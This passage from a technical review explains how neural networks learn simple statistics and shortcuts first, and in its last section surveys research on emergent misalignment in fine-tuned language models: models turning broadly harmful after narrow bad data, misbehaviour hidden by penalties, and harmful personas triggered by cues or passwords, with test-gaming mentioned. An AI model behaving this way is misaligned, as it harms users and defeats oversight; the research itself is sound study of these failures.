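If all margins must be equal, using the cue is a disadvantage because it raises the margins of ordinary examples and lowers those of the exceptions. Puli and colleagues proved that, in their task, a linear classifier with equal margins uses only the stable feature if there are more examples than input dimensions. They tested several loss functions that encourage equal margins, including one that adds the same penalty on large outputs as *Gradient Starvation*.

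They compared these losses with Just Train Twice, which trains a second time with extra weight on the examples the first network misclassified. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any group of examples with the same label and the same value of the cue. The cue is the background for bird type in Waterbirds, gender for hair colour in CelebA, and the mention of certain identities for toxicity in CivilComments.

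| Dataset | Group labels used for tuning | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Output penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | yes | 70.8% | 71.7% | 80.5% |
| Waterbirds | no | 69.1% | 71.7% | 78.7% |
| CelebA | yes | 72.8% | 75.2% | 81.4% |
| CelebA | no | 57.5% | 53.3% | 70.3% |
| CivilComments | yes | 60.1% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| CivilComments | no | 60.7% | 53.4% | 67.8% |

Each figure averages only two runs, but the penalty did better than ordinary training in all six cases. Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training in two of the three cases without group labels. Such methods depend on the cue noticeably affecting how well the network fits each example. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports that the cue does raise or lower an example's loss, however strong the example's core feature is. Someone still has to decide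 how long to train the first network and how much weight to give its errors, and those choices are hard to check without group labels.

Other changes to training may work similarly. Puli and colleagues found that high learning rates and strong weight decay limited the margins, and *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also links high learning rates to less reliance on spurious cues.

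Lim and colleagues replied in 2026 that controlling the margins does not always remove the preference for the shortcut. They proved that, as the output penalty grows, a linear network trained with the logistic loss approaches the same decision boundary as one trained with squared error. In their model, that boundary still favours the features of large clusters. With a strong penalty, the boundary of a small ReLU network also moved to the one that squared error produced.

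The two results are compatible because they assume different data. In Puli and colleagues' task, the stable feature equals the label exactly, so using it alone reduces the squared error to zero. In Lim and colleagues' model, the points are scattered around the centre of each cluster, and no linear function gives exactly +1 or −1 for all of them. Minimizing the squared error then means trading off errors across clusters, with more weight on the large ones. Real images vary a lot in this way, so equal margins are unlikely to remove every shortcut.

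### Represented but not used

A network that relies on a cue may still have learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird to different degrees. They then tested it on the usual pictures, with matching and mismatched backgrounds, and on birds in front of plain grey:

| Training pictures with a matching background | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
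|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Without the misleading backgrounds, the network recognised the birds almost as well as one trained on balanced data, so the backgrounds caused most of the errors.

This suggested a remedy that takes little compute, *last-layer retraining*. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network as usual, discard its last layer and keep all the others fixed. They then fit a new last layer on a small held-out set with the same number of examples from each group. The new layer can only reweight features the network already computes, so any improvement comes from information the network represented but did not use properly.

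They compared the worst-group accuracy with that of Just Train Twice and Group DRO. Group DRO gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest loss, and it needs a group label for every training example. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, words such as "never" are a cue for contradiction.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Last layer retrained |
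|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

Results for the same method differ between papers, as with the two figures for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, so small differences in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another. The gain over ordinary training is large on all four datasets, but average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments when weighted by the group sizes in training.

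Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, retrained the last layer of networks to find out why Group DRO works. On Waterbirds, retraining raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary network from 68.8% to 91.1%, while a network trained with Group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. On the other datasets, specialised training helped by at most 1 to 2 percentage points after retraining. Group DRO therefore seems to improve mainly how the last layer weights the features, and to improve the features themselves much less.

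However, the image networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, and the language networks on books and Wikipedia. They may have been able to recognise a bird before they were trained on any misleading backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues also found core features in networks trained from scratch on the stacked pictures, even when the digit on top perfectly predicted the label and the lower half showed other digits or clothes. But in the hardest case, with cars and trucks below a perfectly predictive digit, a new last layer could not recover the core feature accurately.

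### How much of the representation each feature takes

A network may represent two features very unequally even when it computes them equally well. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network on 32 binary inputs to compute two features, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was the parity of four others. Neither feature predicted the other.

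The network learned the easy feature almost at once and eventually predicted both features perfectly on new data. Yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer, and its share kept growing while the network was learning the hard feature, parity. When the examples were plotted along the two directions with the most variation, they formed two clusters that corresponded only to the easy feature. Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the network had not learned parity.

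Learning order explains part of the gap between the easy and hard features. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. They suggest that the rest of the gap arises because a network can compute a complex feature in several ways. For example, it can compute exclusive-or as "either input but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network may use much of its representation for these intermediate steps without representing the final answer strongly. The gap disappeared when they counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs and also trained the hard feature first.

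*Representation biases* (2025) notes that other researchers have observed similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data. The size of a feature in the representation is therefore a poor measure of how much the network uses it. Being able to read a feature from the representation doesn't prove that the network uses it either. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, a linear classifier could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

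### Whether retraining is enough

Last-layer retraining works less well when the original network has learned the core feature poorly. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images without reliable textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

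Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on medical data, last-layer retraining can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. Higher worst-group accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a classifier has stopped using a cue.

Last-layer retraining had also seemed to help when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data, which was hard to explain. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues first suspected that the representations of training examples shrink towards their class average, which the majority group dominates (*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, 2025). The representations of held-out examples would not shrink, so a new last layer trained on them could find a better max-margin solution.

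Their experiments on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI did not support this. The representations did not shrink as expected within the usual training time, and the new last layer approached the max-margin solution extremely slowly. The smallest margin also predicted group accuracy poorly. These results are a reason for caution about margin-based explanations of practical networks, whose training usually stops long before the limit the theory describes.

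The balance of the groups explained the results much better. Retraining didn't help when the held-out set had the same balance as the training set, but it helped a lot when the held-out set was more balanced. Two variants that fit the new layer without group labels also turned out to balance the groups indirectly. One gives each class equal weight, and the other gives more weight to examples the original network did badly on.

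## Which statistics of images and text networks learn first

The slab data and the stacked pictures were designed with known features that predict the label, but nobody has a list of these features for ordinary photographs or text. To test what networks learn first from photographs and text, researchers sort the information in the data by statistical order and measure which orders a network's predictions depend on at each point in training.

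### Means, covariances and higher orders

First-order statistics are averages, such as the average brightness of one pixel across all pictures of ships. Second-order statistics describe pairs of values, such as the covariance of two pixels. This is the average product of their deviations from their means, so it is positive if they tend to be bright together. Higher-order statistics involve products of three or more values.

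Three imaginary tasks show the difference. Each picture has three pixels, each bright (+1) or dark (−1), and class A contains all the pictures that obey the task's rule. Class B has the same values with opposite signs.

| Rule for class A | Average of pixel 1 | Average of pixel 1 × pixel 2 | Average of all three multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 is bright | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pixels 1 and 2 match | 0 | +1 | 0 |
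| An odd number of pixels is bright | 0 | 0 | +1 |

In the task with the odd number, both classes have the same means and covariances, so a network that uses only these statistics cannot do better than chance.

If distributional simplicity bias holds, networks use these statistics in ascending order. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt illustrate this with a single neuron that separates two rectangular clouds of points. Its boundary stays a straight line throughout training, so its function never becomes more complex, but the line's direction changes. At first the direction depends only on the difference between the class means. Then the covariances within each class affect it, and finally fourth-order statistics turn the line towards the perfect boundary.

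The size of the weights explains this order. Each weight's update includes the average of its input times the label, which doesn't depend on the other weights. The update also includes products of two inputs, multiplied by one weight, and products of four inputs, multiplied by three. The terms with these products contribute little while the neuron's weighted sum is small.

### Networks trained on simplified copies

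Refinetti and colleagues studied deep networks by experiment because the equations for one neuron do not apply to them. They made copies of CIFAR-10 that preserve only part of its statistics, trained a ResNet-18 on each copy from the same initial weights, and tested each network on real CIFAR-10 images.

| Training pictures | What they preserve in each class | Accuracy matches training on real pictures for |
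|---|---|---|
| Random samples from a normal distribution | means and covariances | about 50 steps |
| Output of one generator network per class | also some higher-order statistics | about 1,000 steps |
| Output of a large diffusion model | more of the higher-order statistics | about 2,000 steps |

The normally distributed samples look like coloured noise to a person, but for 50 steps the network trained on real photographs was no more accurate than the one trained on these samples. A two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer also learned the statistics in the same order. So did a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, so random initial weights are not the only cause.

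Two networks with equal accuracy may still get different pictures right, so the match in accuracy is indirect evidence about what they use. The copies are also ranked only partly by statistical order. No distribution can have freely chosen statistics up to order three or four and none beyond, so Refinetti and colleagues had to use generated images of increasing realism above the second order.

### Networks tested on edited pictures

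Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the design in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They trained networks on real pictures and, during training, tested them on artificial ones. This shows more directly what an ordinary network responds to.

In one test, researchers gave pictures from one class the means and covariances of another class while altering the pictures as little as possible. An aeroplane could then have the colour statistics of a bird but still be recognisable as an aeroplane. A network that ignores such edits should choose the new class well under 10% of the time, 10% being the chance level for ten classes. ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, chose it over 40% of the time after about 1,000 of its 65,536 training steps on CIFAR-10. Matching only each pixel's distribution, without the covariances, had its greatest effect at about step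 500.

In the other test, the pictures were random except for their low-order statistics. Accuracy peaked early on pictures with the right first-order statistics, and peaked later and higher on pictures that also had the right covariances. On some datasets, networks early in training classified pictures with independently drawn pixels more accurately than real pictures.

The networks later lost much of this ability, and their accuracy often fell below chance. The loss was small for handwritten digits, where means and covariances alone produce recognisable digits. The lower accuracy on random pictures is ambiguous, because these pictures lack the shapes that a trained network may need for any decision. The edited pictures still contain those shapes, yet late networks largely stopped assigning them to the new class. This is good evidence that the networks did not keep relying on means and covariances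 after using them early in training.

Belrose and colleagues give an informal reason why networks learn low-order statistics first. If the loss is smooth enough, its average over the data can be written as a sum of terms, one for each statistic. Each term is the statistic times the loss's sensitivity to it, divided by a factorial that is typically 2 for order two, 6 for order three and 24 for order four. High-order terms therefore start small and gain influence as training raises the sensitivities. This argument assumes that the sensitivities are not large at the start, so it supports the expected order but does not prove it.

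### Amplitude before phase

In pictures, second-order information can also be separated more exactly from higher-order information. Any picture is a sum of waves, each with a frequency, a direction, an *amplitude* (its strength) and a *phase* (its position). If the statistics are the same everywhere in the picture, as they nearly are in a patch of cloth, the amplitudes determine the covariances and the phases affect only higher-order statistics. Edges depend on phase, because they appear where many waves line up. A picture that combines the phases of a bird picture with the amplitudes of a snake picture looks like a noisy bird.

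Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, trained a two-layer network with 30 hidden units to tell cotton from lace. They tested it on ordinary patches and on patches whose phases they had swapped between the classes. When the network first began to improve, it did about equally well on both, so it was using amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped patches, because it had started to use phases. Learning amplitudes before phases is separate from the preference for low frequencies, since every wave has both.

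Phase information alone can be very hard to learn. In a simplified model, a single neuron must distinguish random patterns from patterns in which one wave has an altered phase. Ricci and colleagues proved that if all waves are equally strong on average, SGD fails with far fewer than N³ steps and succeeds with well over N³·log²N, where N is the number of pixels. For a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, N³ is about 17 million, and for 32 × 32 pixels it is about 1.1 billion.

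Networks trained on real pictures learn phases much sooner. In natural images, amplitude falls roughly in inverse proportion to frequency, so a few low-frequency waves contain most of the variance. Ricci and colleagues tested whether this matters by training on two altered versions of the textures. In one, every amplitude was 1, and learning started much later than on the original patches. In the other, both classes had the natural amplitudes of cotton, so amplitude could not help to distinguish them, yet the network learned considerably faster than with flat amplitudes. The same happened with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet.

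A possible explanation comes from their model, in which the neuron's initial alignment with the relevant wave is about 1/√N. The phase signal in the loss depends on the fourth power of this alignment and the square of the wave's variance λ, so its size is about λ²/N². For N = 256, that is 1/65,536 if λ is 1, but 1/256 if λ is √N = 16. Ricci and colleagues conjecture that when λ is √N, the number of steps is almost proportional to N, but they have not proved this because they did not calculate the effect of the randomness in SGD.

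In a simulation with N = 300, six waves were strong, but only one of them had an altered phase. The neuron aligned with all six by about step 100,000, then dropped the five useless ones. Its loss began to fall only after a million steps.

Learning second-order structure first therefore helped the neuron find the higher-order signal. Unlike the cue x3 in the exclusive-or problem, the shared amplitudes do not help predict the label, so they do not weaken the training signal for the harder feature.

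### Learning to remove noise

The order also appears in tasks without class labels. Diffusion models, which generate images, learn by predicting the noise added to a picture. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained such a model on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. For about the first 1,000 training steps, it removed noise equally well from real pictures and from random samples with the same means and covariances. After that it did better on real pictures, so it had begun to use their higher-order statistics. The order was the same for photographs of celebrities.

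The theory considers d-dimensional inputs that differ from ordinary noise along two directions. The variance is larger along the first, and only the fourth-order statistics differ along the second. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a one-neuron denoiser needs about d samples to find the first direction and at least d³ to find the second. For d = 100, that is about 100 samples and at least a million.

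The gap disappears if the random quantities that determine an input's position along the two directions are correlated. About d samples are then enough to learn both directions, again ignoring logarithmic factors, if the initial weights have matching signs along both. Bardone and colleagues note that their estimate for isolated higher-order statistics is too pessimistic for real images, where the diffusion model began to use higher-order statistics quickly. Such correlations may partly explain this, as may the shared amplitudes that Ricci and colleagues studied.

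### Unigrams, bigrams and longer sequences

In text, the simplest statistics are the frequencies of short sequences. An *n-gram* is n tokens in a row, called a *unigram* when n is 1, a *bigram* when n is 2, and a *trigram* when n is 3. A unigram model predicts the next token from overall token frequencies, so its output is the same for any preceding text and has interaction order 0. A bigram model uses the previous token, so it has order 1. A trigram model uses the previous two tokens and can represent an interaction between them.

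Belrose and colleagues proved that these frequencies correspond to the statistics used for images. Suppose we write each token as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the token. The average of the entry for "the" is then the frequency of "the". Multiplying one token's entry for "the" by the next token's entry for "cat" gives 1 if the text reads "the cat" and 0 otherwise, so the average of this product is the frequency of that bigram.

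They used this to test Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and public checkpoints (copies saved during training). The test texts were random sequences drawn from unigram and bigram models of Pythia's training data. The models' loss on these texts reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for unigram text than for bigram text. It then rose until about step 1,000, as the models began to predict structure that random text lacks.

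After that, the loss fell again, which did not happen in the image classifiers. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, which means adapting to a pattern within the current text. In the largest model, predictions for bigram text improved from the start to the end of a sequence only after step 8,000, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. In smaller models, the loss tended to rise again late in training.

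### How much simple statistics explain

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 checkpoints from models including transformers, Mamba and RWKV. The latter two do not use a transformer's attention. For over 110,000 words in natural sentences, they compared the probability each model gave the word with three simple quantities: the word's overall frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words.

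Word frequency and similarity of meaning gained influence first. The influence of frequency then fell while that of the 5-gram probability rose, and eventually all three influences changed more slowly. When frequency had the most influence, the three quantities together explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in each model's log-probabilities. This share then fell but stayed above half for the rest of training, even in the largest models.

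These percentages measure agreement and do not identify what the models compute. A common continuation is often the correct one, so any good language model will agree with 5-gram probabilities to some extent. The change over time is stronger evidence. In all three architectures, correlations with n-grams peaked in order of length, from one word to five.

The frequencies of long sequences are hard to estimate because most of them occur rarely or never. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) therefore used transformers that square their intermediate results between layers. With n layers, such a model can represent interactions among at most 2^(n−1) + 1 tokens, including the predicted one. The limits for 2, 4 and 6 layers are 3, 9 and 33 tokens.

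Rende and colleagues trained these models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and used them to rewrite 620 passages word by word. The results for the lowest limit include phrases such as "very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". They then trained BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, on the original stories and tested it on the rewritten ones:

| Largest interaction in the test text | BERT's loss |
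|---|---|
| 3 tokens | changes little after 10,000 steps |
| 9 tokens | improves until about 30,000 steps |
| 33 tokens | still improving at 100,000 steps |

During the first sharp improvement, around steps 5,000 to 6,000, the loss was nearly the same on all the test texts, so the early gains did not depend on high-order interactions. A small GPT model, which predicts the next token, stopped improving on low-order text within 500 steps but kept improving on high-order text. The main weakness is that every rewritten passage began as real text and may retain traces of it, although Rende and colleagues found that more rewriting made little difference to the loss.

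### What the early weights contain

These experiments compare predictions. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, calculated the weights themselves for a transformer that consists only of attention layers and starts with weights near zero. Early in training, three kinds of corpus statistics describe them:

- how often one token directly follows another, such as "truck" after "red"
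- how similar the tokens that precede two words are, which groups "happy" with "sad" and "excited"
- how often one token appears anywhere earlier in the text before another, such as "pond" before "fish"

After s steps with learning rate η, the output weights are approximately sη times the table of bigram statistics. The value weights, which determine what information attention passes on, grow as (sη)²/2, and the weights that determine where attention goes grow as roughly (sη)⁴/8. For sη = 0.02, these factors are 0.02, 0.0002 and 0.00000002. They multiply different tables of statistics, so they give only a rough comparison, but the order in which the weights grow is clear. The output weights receive a gradient immediately. The value weights receive almost none until the output weights have grown, and the attention weights depend on both. This dependence makes networks with small initial weights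 learn in stages.

Im and colleagues checked the formulas on a three-layer model trained on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. They compared the predicted and learned weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. At a low learning rate, the similarity stayed above 0.998 for 100 epochs. At a rate ten times higher, it was still above 0.7 after 100 epochs, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. In Pythia-1.4B, which has components that the theory omits, early token associations also closely matched the predicted ones in almost all layers. They later drifted from the predictions, starting in the layers nearest the input.

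The association between "pond" and "fish" is a single-feature cue from the wider text, much like a topic, because it does not depend on the two words being adjacent or on any third word. Michaelov and colleagues found that similarity of meaning gains influence early, alongside word frequency, which also suggests that language models learn such cues near the start of training.

### After the bigram stage

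Every model that Michaelov and colleagues tested, including the best ones, went through an early stage of matching word frequencies and bigrams, then went on to learn much more. Matching bigram statistics at step 200 is therefore no sign that the finished model will be poor. The largest models moved furthest from low-order n-grams, and they began to outperform smaller models on standard benchmarks only after the early stage.

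The models retained some of what they learned early. Biderman and colleagues cite Chang and Bergen's *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) as evidence that language models form a subnetwork for bigram prediction early in training. According to Michaelov and colleagues, these bigram circuits persist but seem to become less effective and less distinct. Late in training, the models still gave frequent words more probability than the 5-gram statistics justified.

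Relying on common word sequences can lead language models to make errors when the common continuation is wrong. Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models still predicted common sequences, or words related to the context, when they should not have. The problem persisted in larger models and models trained on more data, and may have become worse in some cases.

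## Language-model fine-tuning: general shifts, context cues and conditional behaviour

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. A pretrained language model left the bigram stage long ago and already recognises topics, languages and text formats, so fine-tuning mostly connects existing features to a new behaviour. Simple rules may still have an advantage. If the new data consist of bad medical advice, for instance, the model could learn rules of different orders:

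| Interaction order | Rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | give bad advice on everything |
| 1 | give bad advice if the question is medical |
| 2 | give bad advice if the question is medical and the prompt contains a password |

These orders count features that the model already computes, so being a medical question counts as one feature even though recognising it may involve many words. The levels also overlap, because a general change of character can lead to conditional behaviour. For example, a model that has learned to game its tests might cheat on hard problems but not on easy ones. Most fine-tuning experiments examine only the finished model, so they give better evidence of what it relies on after training than of the order in which it learned.

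### From bad medical advice to broad misalignment

*Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which Betley's team trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

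*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) examines why models learn much more than such data require. In an early round of experiments, the researchers fine-tuned a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

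One experiment tried to limit the model's bad advice to medicine by adding good advice on other subjects to the fine-tuning data. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data. At a dilution of 1 to 12, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, worked better. While the model trained on the medical examples, the penalty kept its output probabilities on other subjects close to those of the original model. The resulting model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to general ones, so the model can learn the narrow rule. With a weaker penalty, the model also passed the general test at first. But general misalignment appeared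 when the researchers scaled up the weight changes from fine-tuning, so the weaker penalty had only hidden it.

They then compared the narrow and general solutions in three ways. To test efficiency, they rescaled the weight changes and measured the loss on the medical examples. The general solution reached a lower loss, typically with smaller weight changes. To test stability, they added random changes at right angles to the learned ones, and the narrow solution deteriorated faster at every noise level. When they removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training, it became generally misaligned.

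The difference in loss is partly expected, because the narrow model was trained with an extra penalty and not on the medical examples alone. The reversion test is better evidence, since both solutions are then trained on the same objective. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for alternatives by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong runs with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

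Incidental properties of the data can still distort such experiments. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in response length largely explained why a few aligned examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, fine-tuning could again push the models back and forth between misalignment and alignment.

### What a condition costs

One proposed explanation for the general solution's lower loss is that a conditional model sometimes fails to detect that a question is medical. The loss on an answer is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it. Suppose a generally misaligned model gives every bad answer a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. A conditional model gives 0.95 when it detects a medical question, for a loss of 0.05, but only 0.01 when it misses one, for a loss of 4.6. If it misses 5% of the questions, its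 average loss is 0.28. Its loss is lower than the general model's only if it misses fewer than about 1.2%.

One objection is that language models recognise medical questions very easily. A model could also treat every doubtful question as medical, but that would not lead it to say it would invite Hitler to dinner.

Defenders of the explanation reply that the condition can add to the loss even if every training example is medical, because the model may be unsure whether it applies. A question about a sore jaw might be medical or dental, and the model must also judge whether it is the kind of question that calls for bad advice. If the model is 95% sure, it has to lower its probability for the bad answer accordingly, which adds −log 0.95 ≈ 0.05 to the loss. The unconditional rule avoids this extra loss. If this is right, a narrow model should be less confident in bad answers to questions that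 look less medical. The early experiments did not test that prediction.

Neither version explains why bad medical advice and extreme political views belong together. The association probably comes from pretraining, since a character who gives bad medical advice in a text often holds extreme views too. Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution has more influence than the narrow one on the text distribution used in pretraining, which fits this account. An order-0 shift may therefore be easy to learn only when the model already has a single feature that produces it.

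The training data also put little pressure on the model to learn the condition. When every example is medical, "always give bad advice" and "give bad advice on medical questions" fit the data equally well. However, experiments show that models often do learn to condition their behaviour on a fixed prompt, even though the same argument implies that they should ignore any property shared by all the examples.

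### Behaviour confined to a training prompt

*Inoculation prompting* uses the training prompt to limit what a model learns. Developers add an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leave it out when they use the model. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), this works because the instruction already brings the model closer to the behaviour in the examples, which reduces the training pressure to make that behaviour general.

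*Inoculation Prompting* reports a toy case in which the training answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. The instruction also affected how well the model learned to use capitals, so it did not separate the two behaviours perfectly.

The model may simply have learned to use Spanish when the instruction is present. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this *conditionalisation*. After fine-tuning, the model shows a behaviour much more strongly when prompts contain a pattern from the training prompts than when it is given varied prompts that lack the pattern. The pattern need not be related to the behaviour. One of their fixed training prompts stated that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise.

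In one experiment, a Qwen2.5 model learned pairs of traits, such as answering in French and being playful, from about 10,000 examples. Adding a fixed, irrelevant prompt to the training examples partly or fully suppressed some traits when the test prompts did not contain it. A fixed instruction to be playful suppressed both French and playfulness. When thousands of rewordings replaced that instruction, the model recovered most of its French but became only slightly more playful.

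Riché and Warncke rated the evidence from seven setups. Some of them use emergent misalignment as the unwanted trait:

| Training data | Irrelevant prompts suppress some traits | Rewording the inoculation prompt restores traits |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of style and language traits | strong | strong |
| Spanish in capital letters | no | strong |
| Bad medical advice | moderate | strong |
| Insecure code | moderate | strong |
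| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | moderate | strong |
| Persuasive but sometimes toxic arguments | moderate | inconclusive |
| Code written to pass particular tests | inconclusive | inconclusive |

Rewording usually brought back some of the unwanted trait as well as the wanted one. With insecure code, rewording removed the protection against emergent misalignment. In that setup, even using a different ordinary system prompt at test time than in training reduced misalignment considerably. But the results are uneven, and each data point comes from a single random seed. In the Spanish setup, irrelevant prompts even helped the traits to generalise.

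Conditionalisation also doesn't explain all of inoculation's effects. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Prompts that asked for the trait worked better than placebo prompts, and part of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. If training had merely tied the misalignment to the prompt, it should have returned in full.

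### A general shift behind a context cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that the same model can look aligned or broadly misaligned, depending on a cue. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They then asked questions unrelated to code, with and without a system prompt that requested the answer as a Python string:

| Model | Share of insecure code | Misaligned without the code cue | Misaligned with the code cue |
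|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, a fifth of the training recipes were for fish and contained poison, while the others were harmless. After training on these recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. When a question about boredom on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. Adding "in the maritime industry" to a question about making money quickly raised the rate from 0% to 4.3%.

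When the cue was present, the models went beyond writing insecure code or poisonous recipes and showed the same wide range of harmful behaviour as other models with emergent misalignment. The training had therefore produced a general shift in character (order 0 with respect to the subject of the question) that a single cue could switch on (order 1).

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lowers the loss both by changing the model's general tendencies and by tying tendencies to particular contexts. Even GPT-4o trained only on insecure code shows both effects, as its rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled the coding task. Benign data removes much of the general change because it penalises misbehaviour in ordinary conversations, but not in contexts missing from the data.

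This partly reconciles the medical experiments with conditionalisation. A topic and a fixed prompt can limit a behaviour to different degrees, and a test can show that a behaviour depends on a condition only by varying that condition. If the medical and general questions use the same chat format, a behaviour that depends on that format looks unconditional. Riché and Warncke found that emergent misalignment from medical data was strongest when the system prompts in training and testing matched.

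The neural tangent kernel may help explain why a prompt shared by all training examples can matter, even though it doesn't help predict their outputs. If the network processes inputs with and without the prompt differently, a change learned with the prompt may carry over only weakly to inputs without it.

Soligo and colleagues found broad misalignment when only a sixth of the training data was harmful, while Dubiński and colleagues found almost none on standard questions when 90% was. The studies used different models and different benign data. Insecure code looks very different from friendly conversation, so a model can easily use the difference as a cue, whereas medical and financial advice can look much alike. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the fish recipes closely resembled the harmless ones. A clearer test would be to train one model on one set of harmful answers,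 vary topic and prompt format separately, and measure both effects throughout training.

### Conditions with two parts

A model can also learn a behaviour that depends on a combination of cues. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmful examples with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The examples gave answers that matched Hitler's biography, always in an unusual format. With both the format and the system prompt, the trained models almost always gave their name as Hitler. With the format alone, seven of the ten models did so in at most 1% of cases. The researchers found nothing unusual in tests without the format.

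The second condition was less specific than it seems. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the persona at a substantial rate, even though it is an instruction to do the opposite. The models seem to have responded partly to the prompt's wording rather than its meaning. This does not always happen, since a different inoculation prompt produced a much more specific condition.

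Training examples can teach a model more exactly when to show a behaviour by including cases where it should not. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used data in which 95% of the answers combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one. They trained on these answers with an inoculation prompt, and paired the remaining clean answers with varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait. Repeating the clean answers until they filled a quarter of the training positions greatly reduced the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts and preserved more of the wanted trait than standard inoculation did.

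They then tied the unwanted trait to a password. They paired the mixed answers with the inoculation prompt plus the correct password, and clean answers with the inoculation prompt alone, incorrect passwords or unrelated prompts. In all six setups, the inoculation prompt and correct password together produced the unwanted trait far more often than incorrect or altered passwords did. On average, the two together also had a much stronger effect than the correct password without the inoculation prompt or the inoculation prompt without a password.

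This shows that fine-tuning can teach an order-2 rule, but an "and" rule is much easier than exclusive-or. Suppose x1 and x2 are each +1 when their cue is present and −1 when it is absent, all four combinations are equally common, and y is +1 only when both cues are present. Then

y = −½ + ½·x1 + ½·x2 + ½·x1·x2

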